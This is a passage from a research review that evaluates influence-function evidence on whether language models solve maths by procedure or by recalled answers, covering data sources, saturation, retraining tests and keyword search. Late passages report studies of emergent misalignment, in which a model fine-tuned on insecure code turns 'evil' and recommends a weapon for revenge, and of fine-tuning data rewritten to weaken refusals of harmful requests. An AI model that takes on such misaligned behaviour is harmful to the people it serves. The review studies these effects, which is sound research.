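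The labels for linear equations fit the procedural view less well. Command R+ most often gave the label for mathematics that contains linear equations without solving them, which it used 13,434 times, sometimes more than once for the same pair. It gave the label for mathematics that solves an equation of the right form only 2,415 times, and the label for code that does so 475 times. Most of the influential documents seem to show what an equation looks like rather than how to solve one. Ruis and colleagues had already concluded from the correlations that superficial features mainly explain the scores for this task.

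Command R+ probably applied its labels too broadly. It labelled 2,490 pairs for the 7B model's slope questions, about a quarter, as containing mathematics that calculates the slope between two numbers, whereas the researchers' search by hand had found slope methods of any kind in 2 percent of the top 100 places. The two searches covered different depths, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. Command R+ also labelled nearly every document as containing step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers discarded that label after checking some of the documents. They report the labels only for highly ranked documents, so there is no baseline for how often Command R+ would give the same labels to randomly chosen mathematical text.

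### Where the documents came from

The source of a document is easier to establish, because the pretraining data came from named datasets. Ruis and colleagues counted how many of the most influential documents came from each dataset and divided this by the number expected from a random draw. A multiplier of 1 means that a source is as common among influential documents as in the training data. These are the most over-represented sources among the top 50 documents:

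| Questions | Model | Leading source | Next source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 7B | Maths and trivia, 27 | Wikipedia, 5 |
| Facts | 35B | Maths and trivia, 16 | Wikipedia, 6 |
| Reasoning | 7B | StackExchange, 50 | Maths and trivia, 24 |
| Reasoning | 35B | StackExchange, 62 | Maths and trivia, 21 |

StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer websites, many of them about programming or mathematics. It can have a multiplier of 62 only if it makes up less than about 1.6 percent of the training data, because a source can fill at most 50 places.

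Other code datasets had multipliers of about 2 for reasoning questions among the top 5,000 to 50,000 documents, compared with about 0.5 for factual questions. To check that documents from these datasets contain code, the researchers took the 500 documents that appeared most often among the 7B model's 5,000 most influential for reasoning questions and classified them by content. The vast majority were code, which was much rarer in random samples.

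Ruis and colleagues conclude that code is important for mathematical reasoning, but the control questions weaken that conclusion. StackExchange and code were also over-represented for the reasoning controls, which require no reasoning. At least part of the effect must therefore come from something the controls share with the real questions, possibly the instruction to think step by step or the style of a chat assistant's reply. ArXiv papers were much more over-represented for the real reasoning questions than for their controls, and the same was true of Wikipedia for the factual questions. Ruis and colleagues suggest that arXiv may be the source that truly matters for reasoning, and Wikipedia for facts.

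Sources made up of questions and answers may score so highly because of their format. To separate format from content, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, four-option multiple choice, or structured data, and measured how closely the examples' gradients aligned. After a correction for noise, similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same format, but near 0 for the same benchmark in different kinds of format. The pattern held for models with 1 to 13 billion weights.

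Kim and colleagues measured gradient similarity without a Hessian on fine-tuning examples, and they say the influence of pretraining documents is a separate question. The formats of their examples also differ more sharply than those of two web pages usually do. But the "maths and trivia" category ranked first for facts and second for reasoning. Both results could come from a similar layout of short questions and answers, but not from a shared procedure.

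### Helpful and harmful documents from the same sources

The researchers also counted the sources of the documents with the most negative scores and found almost the same pattern as at the top of the ranking. StackExchange, code, arXiv, and maths and trivia were again over-represented for reasoning. For the 7B model, code made up the vast majority of the documents that recurred most often among the 5,000 most negative.

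Calling code or StackExchange "helpful" for reasoning would therefore be misleading on this evidence. A high multiplier at both ends means that documents from a source tend to have strong effects, in one direction or the other. Ruis and colleagues counted the documents at each end, but these counts don't show whether the positive effects outweigh the negative ones. Removing all the code from the training data might lower the probability of the completions, raise it or leave it much the same. The researchers leave open which kinds of code help and which do harm.

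A document is "helpful", meaning it has a positive score, if it made this particular completion more likely, including its wording. Suppose a forum post asks for the slope between two points and the reply is one correct line of Python. Training on it would make the model more likely to answer such questions in code, and therefore less likely to begin with "To find the slope of the line", as the 7B model did in one completion. The post could get a negative score even though it teaches the right method. A page with wrong arithmetic but the same phrasing as the completion could get a positive score.

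In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by measuring the influence of whole categories of text. They judged the scores of single documents too noisy to show which parts of the training data support which abilities. Using OLMo3-7B, whose training data is public, they added up influence within 576 categories, each combining one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. They then compared pairs of benchmarks, such as one on social reasoning and one on scientific reasoning, to find the categories that mattered more for one than for the other. Social and scientific reasoning drew on clearly different parts of the data, and the difference was sharper for reasoning than for knowledge.

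Matlin and colleagues also tested the direction of the effect with machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to remove what it learned from chosen text. When they made the model forget topics with high scores, such as literature for social reasoning, its performance on the matching benchmark fell more than it did in random baselines. They call this partial validation. The same selective effect appeared in two other models trained on different public datasets, but the influential categories changed with the dataset. The multipliers for Command R may therefore reflect how Cohere assembled its training data as much as which text supports mathematical reasoning.

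## Could memorised answers matter without ranking high?

Ruis and colleagues found that documents containing the answers to reasoning steps almost never ranked near the top, and concluded that the models don't recall those answers. The conclusion would be wrong if such documents mattered without ranking high. They might be so rare that the sample missed them, so common that each one adds almost nothing, or so well learned that scores computed at the end of training no longer reflect their effect. The models could also have learned the answers from the fine-tuning data or stored them in the attention weights, and the researchers didn't score either of these.

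### Rare documents that the sample missed

The sample covers about 0.25 percent of a trillion-token corpus. If 10 documents in such a corpus contain a particular calculation, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 2.5 percent. With 100 documents it is 22 percent, and with 1,000 it is 92 percent. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the documents at the top of their rankings might therefore be relatively uninfluential, and that the step answers might rank high in a search of the full training data.

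The researchers give three reasons for thinking this unlikely. One is that the top documents are clearly relevant to the questions, and that the sample contains many step answers that rank low. The relevance of the top documents is weak evidence, because the best matches for a mathematical question will tend to be mathematical even if something far more influential lies outside the sample. The low-ranking step answers are better evidence because the sample was random, so a page in it that contains 5 + 4 = 9 should be typical of the pages with that sum that the researchers didn't draw. But this argument works only for arithmetic, because outside the top 500 they found only three step answers for slopes and equations.

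Another reason is that scores for questions of the same type have a highly significant correlation. This doesn't answer the objection, because the correlation would look the same if each answer also depended on a few unscored documents. The last reason is that the control questions mostly didn't show the same patterns. This helps to rule out layout as the explanation, but the models could copy every control answer from the prompt, so the controls can't show whether stored answers are missing from the sample.

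Ruis and colleagues also argue that a model is unlikely to learn subtraction and multiplication of small numbers by retrieving from infrequent data. This is more persuasive than the other three arguments, and research on facts supports it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models are more likely to recall facts that occur more often in the pretraining data. So if a calculation is rare enough for the sample to miss, the model probably hasn't memorised it. The argument is weaker at intermediate frequencies. The sample has an even chance of missing a calculation that appears in about 280 documents, and a few hundred repetitions might be enough for the model to memorise it.

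Researchers could close this gap without scoring the whole corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues also scored a sample of 5 million sentences, but for each factual question they added the sentences they had identified as supporting the fact. For a slope question, researchers could search all the pretraining text for 19 - 62 = -43 and score any matches.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* scored a complete corpus, and its queries included 2,000 simple prompts such as "5+5=". The top documents generally contained arithmetic, but the model answered only 9.7 percent of these prompts correctly, so the result can't show how a model that is good at arithmetic solves such problems.

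### Common sums that each add very little

A sum such as 7 - 4 = 3 could cause the opposite problem, because it may appear in very many documents. In this invented example, researchers have scored all the training data.

| Stored answer | Documents containing it | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | 5 | 0.02 | 0.1 nat |
| A sum | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 10 nats |

A total of 0.1 nat multiplies the probability of a completion by about 1.1, while 10 nats multiplies it by about 22,000. The documents containing the sum therefore have a far larger combined effect than those containing the fact, even though each one scores only 1/200 as much. If 500 worked examples scored 0.0002 each for the question about the sum, they would fill the top 500, and no document containing the answer would appear there.

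The total of 10 nats is approximate, because each score estimates the effect of one document with all the others left in place. Ruis and colleagues note that removing several documents at once can have additional effects that the scores don't capture. If the first thousand examples of a sum teach the model more than the last thousand, multiplying the effect of one more example by 100,000 understates what the whole group contributed.

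There is some evidence that repetition matters for arithmetic. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) found that language models were more accurate at addition and multiplication when the numbers in the question occurred more often in the pretraining data. The gap was very large for multiplication. A general method for multiplying shouldn't depend on how familiar the numbers are. But a model might apply a real method more reliably to numbers it has seen often, so the result doesn't prove that the models memorised the products.

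One reply is that training data also repeats procedures widely, yet documents that show them still rank high. This reply works well for slopes. The formula (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1) must be far more common than 19 - 62 = -43, but documents showing how to calculate a slope reached the top 100 for most of the slope questions. Repetition therefore can't explain why the much rarer step answers were missing.

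The reply is weaker for arithmetic, since 7 - 4 = 3 may well occur in more documents than lessons about brackets do. A lesson also resembles the model's completion over many lines, in wording and layout as well as method, while a page that contains the sum may match only one short calculation. A lesson could therefore rank high even if an equally common bare sum would not.

Well-known facts are a better comparison. The height of Everest and the capital of Belgium are short, specific answers that must appear many times in the training data, and documents stating them did rank high.

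The number of step answers in the sample also gives a rough idea of how common they are. If each sum appeared in 100,000 documents, a 0.25 percent sample would hold about 250 documents per sum, or 10,000 for the 40 steps in the 20 arithmetic questions. Ruis and colleagues found 43 documents with step answers for all of the 7B model's reasoning questions combined. Their keyword search covered only part of the sample, so the true number is higher, but it would have to be over 200 times higher to match the invented example. If it is close to 43, each step answer occurs in a few hundred pretraining documents, which together would contribute about 0.04 nats at 0.0001 each.

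A direct test would add up the scores of all documents containing the answer to a given step and compare the total with the total for an equal number of documents containing other sums. Ruis and colleagues report totals only for whole sections of the ranking. These were lower for reasoning questions than for most factual ones. That counts against a large hidden contribution from repeated sums, although completion length may explain part of the difference.

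### Text that the model already predicts

Influence functions use gradients at the model's final weights, and text that the model already predicts with near certainty has almost no gradient there. This follows from the loss. Before choosing a token, the model gives each token j a number z_j, known as its logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

If the next token in the document is c, the loss is

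L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Differentiating with respect to the logits gives

∂L/∂z_c = p_c − 1, and ∂L/∂z_j = p_j for every other token j

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is

∇L = (p_c − 1) ∇z_c + Σ_{j≠c} p_j ∇z_j

As p_c approaches 1, the probabilities of the other tokens approach 0, so every term shrinks. Suppose the model read 7 - 4 = 3 early in training and gave the 3 a probability of 0.5. The factor p_c − 1 was then −0.5. If the model now gives the 3 a probability of 0.99, the factor is −0.01, 50 times smaller. A page that changed the model a good deal when the model first read it would change it very little now, and the influence score measures only the present effect.

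The gradient of the query also shrinks, because the 3 in the model's own completion is nearly certain too. The product of the two gradients therefore falls 2,500-fold. Dividing by the curvature offsets part of this drop. In a model with a single weight that decides between two tokens, the curvature is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 to about 0.01, so the score falls only 99-fold. But the damping term keeps the curvature from getting too close to zero, which weakens this offset for the text that the model has learned best.

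Dividing by the length of the document's gradient, as Ruis and colleagues did before searching for answers, doesn't solve the problem either, because most of a 512-token document's gradient comes from tokens that the model predicts badly. The 3 still contributes very little.

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, fine-tuned a language model on sentences that state facts, then tested whether attribution methods could find the sentences that state a given fact. If the model already knew a fact, the sentence taught it nothing, so the methods had nothing to detect. The researchers called this problem "saturation" and, to avoid it, built a second test from invented facts about entities with names like "entity-3300". A simple keyword search beat every attribution method on the original test. The attribution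 methods were much more competitive on the invented facts, although this test also made keyword search harder by reducing the wording that questions and sources shared.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* found that when 100 to 1,000 passages in the pretraining corpus mentioned both entities in a fact, such as a person and their birthplace, nearly 40 percent of the ten most influential passages stated the fact. This share dropped for facts with at least 10,000 such passages. The researchers suggest that the model learns very common facts early, so their gradients are small by the end of pretraining. For example, the model knew that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, but the most influential passage was about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Faulty questions, such as one that asks which country "City" is in, also explain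 part of the drop.

The same study shows that saturation affects the size of an influence much more than its rank. In a test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the researchers trained the model for one more step on a highly ranked sentence. This raised the probability of the correct answer about twice as much for facts the model had got wrong as for facts it had got right. But sentences stating the fact ranked almost equally high in both cases. The average of 1 divided by the rank of the first such sentence was 0.38 for facts the model had got wrong and 0.36 for those it had got right.

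The search for step answers depends on ranks, so saturation should harm it less than it harms the comparison of total influence. Still, a model can get a fact right without being nearly certain of it. The models' predictions are probably closer to certainty for calculations like 7 - 4 = 3, as they are for the most common facts.

A document's influence can also change direction during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to match animals and plants with their features. The "dog" example helped the network with "sparrow" while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but did harm later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without an example confirmed this pattern. Removing an example for only a short period did the most damage when its influence was at its peak. They also found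 sudden changes in influence in language models, for tokens such as delimiters, but did not study arithmetic. If step answers behave similarly, a page with a negative score at the end of training could have helped the model earlier.

The natural remedy is to use the document's gradient from the step at which the model read it. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, analyse methods that do this. For the simplest training rule, the effect on the query's loss of leaving out document d at step s is approximately

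η_s ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ [Π (I − η_t H_t)] ∇L(d, θ_s)

Here η is the learning rate, q is the query and θ_T are the final weights. The product over the later steps t carries the change in the weights forward to the end of training. The last factor uses the weights at step s, before the model had learned the document. But the query's gradient still comes from the final weights, so this solves only half of the problem.

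These estimates also get worse as the learning rate rises and as more training follows step s, so they are least reliable for documents the model read early. Even after Deng and colleagues matched the formula to the actual training rule, its rank correlation with the true effects was between 0.28 and 0.67 for a fine-tuned model with about a billion weights. Ruis and colleagues had only the final checkpoint of pretraining, so they couldn't have used this approach.

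Saturation also makes a low score for a page with 7 - 4 = 3 harder to interpret. A model that has memorised the answer will predict the 3 with near certainty, but so will a model that can subtract, and in both cases further training on the page would change the model little.

### Fine-tuning data and attention weights

Fine-tuning data often includes worked solutions in the style of the models' answers. If Cohere's fine-tuning data contained many short sums with small numbers, the models could have memorised the answers to some steps from it, and no ranking of pretraining documents would show it. This could have happened even if fine-tuning mainly strengthens existing abilities, as Ruis and colleagues assume.

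*Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) extended influence functions to trace a fine-tuned model's prediction back to the pretraining examples. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) adapted this to language models using EK-FAC. With small damping terms, the adapted method was better at finding the pretraining text behind a factual answer than a version that used only the fine-tuned model.

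These methods would improve on Ruis and colleagues' scores, which treat fine-tuning in a simplified way, but they still trace answers to pretraining text. Finding step answers in the fine-tuning data would require scoring the fine-tuning examples, as Schoenegger and Roth did for other models. Ruis and colleagues suggest this as future work.

It is less clear which attention weights the researchers left out, because the main text of their paper says they treated attention as fixed, while an appendix says they included the dense weights inside those layers. If earlier research is right that models store facts mostly in the feed-forward weights, a memorised sum is probably there too, where the scores can detect it. Parts of a procedure, such as copying the right numbers from the question into the next step, are more likely to be in the attention weights. Leaving those weights out might therefore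 hide documents that teach a method rather than documents that contain answers.

Leaving out the attention weights does threaten the finding that individual documents influence reasoning less than factual recall. If reasoning depends more on attention than recall does, scores that ignore attention will make the influence on reasoning look too small. Including these weights is feasible, since *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* used gradients for all of the model's weights except the token embeddings, which turn each token into numbers.

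### Which objections apply more to reasoning than to facts?

An objection that applies equally to facts and reasoning can't explain why the researchers found so many more answers to factual questions than to reasoning questions. Sampling is a problem for both, since few documents mention an obscure fact such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. It is a bigger problem for reasoning only in the slope and equation questions, because answers to their individual steps were very scarce in the sample. To answer those questions from memory, the models would have to have memorised calculations they rarely saw.

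Repetition and saturation matter most for arithmetic with small numbers. The training data probably repeats 7 - 4 = 3 more often than most of the facts in the study, and the models are probably more certain of it. This is a serious weakness because most of the evidence against stored step answers came from arithmetic. The high ranks of documents about Everest and Brussels suggest that repetition doesn't always hide a memorised answer, but they are only two examples. A fairer comparison would match each sum with a fact that appears equally often in the training data and that the model predicts with equal confidence.

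## Do influence scores identify the documents that matter?

Influence-function evidence about reasoning depends on whether high-scoring documents contributed more to a completion than low-scoring ones. Researchers have tested this by retraining models without the high-scoring documents, and by checking whether those documents contain what the model needed to learn. The scores usually do better than chance on both tests, but they are unreliable for individual documents. Almost all of the tests used small models or fine-tuning data.

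### Why retraining is an awkward standard

An influence score is supposed to predict what would happen if the model trained without a document, so the natural check is to retrain without it. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Bae and colleagues later explained much of the mismatch by showing that influence functions estimate the proximal Bregman response function, which is more local than retraining. A failed retraining test is therefore hard to interpret, because the score may still be a good estimate of that function.

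Retraining is also noisy. Two runs on the same data produce different models if the random seed or the order of the documents differs, and removing one document among millions usually changes the model much less than that. Sindlinger and colleagues cite research showing that the effect of leaving out a single example is highly sensitive to this randomness. They add that estimates for single examples tend to miss effects that appear only when a group of examples changes. Tests on language models therefore usually remove hundreds or thousands of examples at once.

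### Removing influential fine-tuning examples

Ruis and colleagues ran their retraining tests on fine-tuning data, because repeating pretraining would have taken far too much compute. They fine-tuned a model on a dataset and measured its performance on 50 held-out examples. They scored every fine-tuning example for its influence on those 50, once with EK-FAC and once with the plain dot product of gradients, which ignores the Hessian. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuned the original model again, repeating this with five random seeds. For comparison, they removed the same number of examples at random.

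The experiments used three datasets. GPT-2, with 124 million weights, was fine-tuned on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and evaluated by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher value means worse predictions. For the other two datasets, DROP and RACE, a Cohere model with 7 billion weights was fine-tuned, from an earlier series than Command R. DROP asks questions about a passage, many of which require adding, subtracting or counting, and the model had to write exactly the right answer. RACE consists of multiple-choice reading questions.

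| Dataset and measure | Examples removed | Random | Plain dot product | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-2, perplexity | 50 of 4,656 | 22.09 | 22.16 | 22.49 |
| Wikitext-2, perplexity | 300 of 4,656 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| DROP, accuracy | 500 of 8,000 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| DROP, accuracy | 1,000 of 8,000 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| DROP, accuracy | 2,000 of 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
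| RACE, accuracy | 1,000 of 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| RACE, accuracy | 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

In every test, removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest hurt performance more than removing examples at random. On DROP, the model answered 57 percent of the questions correctly after losing a random quarter of the data and 38 percent after losing the quarter with the highest EK-FAC scores, a difference of nine or ten questions out of 50. This is useful evidence because influence functions estimate changes in log-probability, and it wasn't obvious that they would also identify examples that affect the number of correct answers.

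EK-FAC's advantage over the plain dot product is less clear. On DROP, removing 2,000 examples chosen by the dot product did about three-quarters as much extra damage as removing 2,000 chosen by EK-FAC, and with 1,000 examples the dot product did slightly more damage. The paper describes EK-FAC's advantage as significant at the other cutoffs, but the gap at 2,000 is 0.05 and each figure has a reported uncertainty of 0.05 or 0.06. On Wikitext-2, EK-FAC did three times as much damage as the dot product. Ruis and colleagues trained for three passes through Wikitext-2 and only one through the other datasets, so they suggest that the Hessian matters more as training goes on.

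They also found that removing the most negatively influential examples from Wikitext-2 improved perplexity more than removing random ones. The results table is puzzling, however, because perplexity with random selection falls from 27.40 to 24.85 as the number of examples rises from 50 to 300, and removing more text at random should not help. A caption describes the experiment as retaining the top examples, and the numbers make more sense if the models trained on only those 50 to 300 examples. On either reading, EK-FAC's selection gave the best results.

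All three tests are easier than the main study's task. The training examples and test questions for DROP are of the same kind, so the scores only had to rank some reading-comprehension examples above others. In the main study, they had to separate, for example, a lesson on slopes from a page about a lunar eclipse among millions of documents. The DROP ranking also combined scores across 50 questions, so errors for any one question could partly cancel out, whereas the main study ranked documents separately for each question.

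### What nobody has tested at 7 and 35 billion weights

The correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between scores with and without the computational shortcuts came from the same fine-tuned GPT-2, using 4,656 training examples and 32 queries. Ruis and colleagues also compared their code with a public implementation of EK-FAC. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.993, and their top 50 lists shared about 47 documents on average. Ruis and colleagues wrote their own code because the public version can't handle models with more than about a billion weights.

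These checks show that the code computes EK-FAC scores and that the extra shortcuts change them little, at least in a small model. But the "full" calculation used for comparison is itself EK-FAC and assumes that layers are independent and attention weights stay fixed, so the checks don't show that EK-FAC scores predict the effect of training data.

Sindlinger and colleagues had a less reassuring result for query batching, which both main studies used to hold compressed query gradients in memory. They compared it with two other compression methods, on a model with 356 million weights and 16 pairs of queries for each type of question. The other two methods agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97, but their correlations with the query-batching scores were only 0.20 to 0.75. This doesn't show which scores were closer to the uncompressed ones, since the other two methods also compress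 the document gradients. The top ten documents were almost as relevant with query batching, at most 6 percentage points behind the best alternative. So compression might disturb the full ranking much more than the top of it, which matters for correlations calculated over all 5 million documents.

Nobody has tested the influence scores for the Command R models against retraining or the proximal Bregman response. Ruis and colleagues split the 35B model's curvature matrices into four blocks, but checked the effect of this only on a model about 280 times smaller. The tests on fine-tuning data used gradients from a single model, whereas the main study combined query gradients from the fine-tuned model with document gradients from the base model. Nobody has checked how combining gradients from two models affects the scores. Ruis and colleagues propose retraining a 7B model on a subset of its pretraining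 data as future work, but say it would be extremely expensive.

### Influential examples that hardly matter when removed

Other groups have had much less success with retraining. The usual reference for the negative view is *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Zhe Li and colleagues, 2025). *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites it, along with a July 2026 post on data filtering, for the finding that removing or upweighting influential examples often has little more effect than doing the same to random ones. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that large influence scores can go with negligible changes in a model's behaviour.

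Luo and colleagues then asked whether the scores had identified the wrong examples or whether removing examples was a weak way to change a model. They fine-tuned four models with between 1 and 7 billion weights and tried to trace the models' refusals to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 such refusals, and selected the top and bottom 2.5 percent. In separate training runs, they deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. The order of the training data stayed fixed so that reshuffling couldn't explain any difference.

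Deleting and reweighting had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the one the scores predicted. The effect also didn't increase steadily across a range of weights. Rewriting the answers had a large and lasting effect, usually larger than that of rewriting the answers of random examples. A second experiment, on refusing dangerous requests, shows the same contrast. The table gives a 7B model's scores on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, where a higher score means safer behaviour. With the unmodified training data, the model scored 0.841.

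| Change to 2.5 percent of the data | Examples scored as helpful | Examples scored as harmful | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite the answers as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the answers to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

If the scores were right, deleting the helpful examples would lower the result and deleting the harmful ones would raise it, but both deletions gave the same result. Doubling the weight of the harmful examples should have made the model less safe, but its score rose slightly. Only the last row shows a clear benefit from choosing examples by influence. That benefit appears on three of the five refusal benchmarks, is negligible on another, and is reversed on the fifth.

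The examples at both ends of the ranking were unusually likely to be about unanswerable questions. One with a high positive score is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, answered with a refusal because she is fictional. One with a high negative score is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", answered with a comparison. Relevant examples therefore did receive extreme scores, but the sign of a score did not reliably predict the effect of removing the example. Similarly, in the Command R rankings, the same sources, such as StackExchange and code, were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents.

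Part of the explanation is that a score estimates the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight near the end of training, while deletion means the model never trains on the example at all. If the other 97.5 percent of the data can teach the same behaviour, deleting a few relevant examples may change little. That could also explain why removal worked for Ruis and colleagues, who took out up to a quarter of a small dataset for a single task.

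The results of Kowal and colleagues fit this explanation. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly in general. They built four fine-tuning sets, each half benign and half misaligned, and ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" trait that another model scored from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting, both with ordinary influence functions and with the group's own method. Training on only the highest-ranked 10 to 20 percent could make a model more "evil" than training on all of the data. With the insecure-code data, the full set produced a score of about 1, and the selected subset roughly ten times that. Because only the misaligned half taught the unwanted behaviour, the ranking could separate the two halves cleanly, and nothing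 in the rest of the data could replace the removed examples.

### Do the top-ranked documents contain what the model learned?

Retraining shows whether a group of documents mattered, but the arguments about reasoning also depend on reading the top-ranked documents and judging what they contributed. For that to work, a high rank should mean that a document has the property the model needed, such as showing how to calculate a slope. Sindlinger and colleagues published the first controlled test of whether it does for pretraining in November 2026.

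Researchers trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, they trained one model on all of the data and another on the same data without the sentences that had the property. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the other got wrong, because they could be fairly confident that the removed sentences had made the difference there. Then they scored 5 million sentences and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked had the property.

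Four of the properties were grammatical patterns. Each test question was a pair of sentences that differed only in whether they followed the pattern, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Removing the sentences with reflexive pronouns lowered the largest model's accuracy on such pairs from 75 percent to 50 percent, the level of guessing. The researchers ranked sentences by how much more they supported the correct sentence in a pair than the incorrect one. The table gives the share of the top ten with the right property, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, and TrackStar uses a simpler substitute for the Hessian, estimated from the gradients.

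| Pattern | Correct and incorrect example | K-FAC | TrackStar | Plain gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | 78% | 77% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 51% | 45% | 35% |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 50% | 15% | 37% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 20% | 12% |

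The same method put a sentence with the right property at the top nearly nine times out of ten for one pattern and three times out of ten for another. Sentences without that property were often still relevant, but a researcher who saw only the top ten could not have known in advance which patterns the method handled well.

The percentages are approximate. When the researchers checked their filter for the "which" pattern by hand, only 62 percent of the sentences it selected had the pattern, and it missed 38 percent of the sentences that had it. The results also depend on how one decides that a model has learned a sentence pair. When the researchers divided each sentence's log-probability by its length, the figure for reflexives rose from 30 to 46 percent, while the figure for words that need a negative fell from 51 to 28 percent, with only eight questions left. The order of the methods did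 not change, and K-FAC remained first on all four patterns. The researchers trained each model with only one random seed.

### Facts, and a comparison with keyword search

The results for facts were worse. A fact in this study is a relation between two entities, such as Paris being the capital of France, and the model had to rank the right answer first in three different wordings. At most 35 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both entities for the model trained on general text, and at most 26 percent for a model trained on Wikipedia.

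With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the sentences ranked in the top ten named only one of the two entities, and 19 percent named both. About 22 percent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these named a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to dividing each score by the size of the document's gradient, which gives a single mention great weight in a very short text. Ruis and colleagues also divided their scores this way before searching for answers, but all their documents were 512 tokens long, so short fragments could not rank highly for this reason.

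A sentence that mentions only Paris might still have helped the model answer correctly if the model has learned that Paris is a common answer to questions about capitals. The retraining doesn't settle this, because for the less common entities the researchers removed sentences naming either entity as well as those naming both. Removal also had a modest effect overall, as the Wikipedia model learned 20.5 percent of the facts that its training data supported and 17.3 percent without the supporting sentences. The model may get some facts right by guessing well or by transferring knowledge from related facts.

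Keyword search is an alternative to influence functions that needs no access to the model. The usual formula is BM25, a relative of the TF-IDF measure that Grosse and colleagues used as a filter. In the grammar test, BM25 found sentences with reflexive pronouns perfectly, because it could match the pronouns themselves. It did about as well as the best influence method on the "which" pattern and worse on the other two. It also did worse on facts, but the test design put it at a disadvantage. The correct and incorrect sentences differed only in the answer, so subtracting one score from the other left BM25 matching on the answer alone. When the researchers ranked by the correct sentence only, BM25 improved substantially.

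*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, the earlier study that introduced TrackStar, found that BM25 keyword search was better than influence scores at retrieving passages that state a fact. Akyürek and colleagues had found the same in a fine-tuned model. But finding text that states a fact is a different task from finding text that changed the model. These results therefore show that influence scores are a poor way to look up sources, but they are weaker evidence that the scores misjudge influence.

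For a reasoning question, keyword search would easily find a page containing 19 - 62 = -43, but it would not favour a JavaScript function that calculates slopes and contains none of the numbers in the question. High influence scores for such functions are therefore interesting, if the scores can be trusted.

### Scores that follow incidental features of the query

An influence score covers the whole completion, including parts unrelated to what the researcher wants to explain. For example, Kowal and colleagues asked a misaligned model how to get revenge on someone. Its answer recommended a weapon but also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free speech law. The researchers grouped the training examples by topic, using features that a second neural network had extracted from a language model's internal activity. Under ordinary influence functions, the most influential topics were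 generic, such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

Their alternative, concept influence, uses a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as being "evil". It replaces f, the log-probability of the completion, with the strength of the activity in that direction, and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. With this change, the most influential topics for the same answer were historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. Filtering by these scores changed the trait more than filtering by ordinary scores did. The correlation between the two kinds of score was between 0.37 and 0.45 on three of the four datasets, so changing the quantity being explained changed the ranking considerably, even with the same model, training data and Hessian.

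The revenge example is a single query, and the topics came from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. But it illustrates the same problem that layout and stock phrases cause in the scores for worked solutions.

### Would another method give the same ranking?

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, with 1,000 training examples for each, and found little agreement about which documents matter. Agreement would have been some reassurance, because they make different assumptions. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models (which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers), and shared words. Rankings from different families had little in common, and this hardly changed with the model or its size. Even within the gradient family, whole rankings were only weakly correlated.

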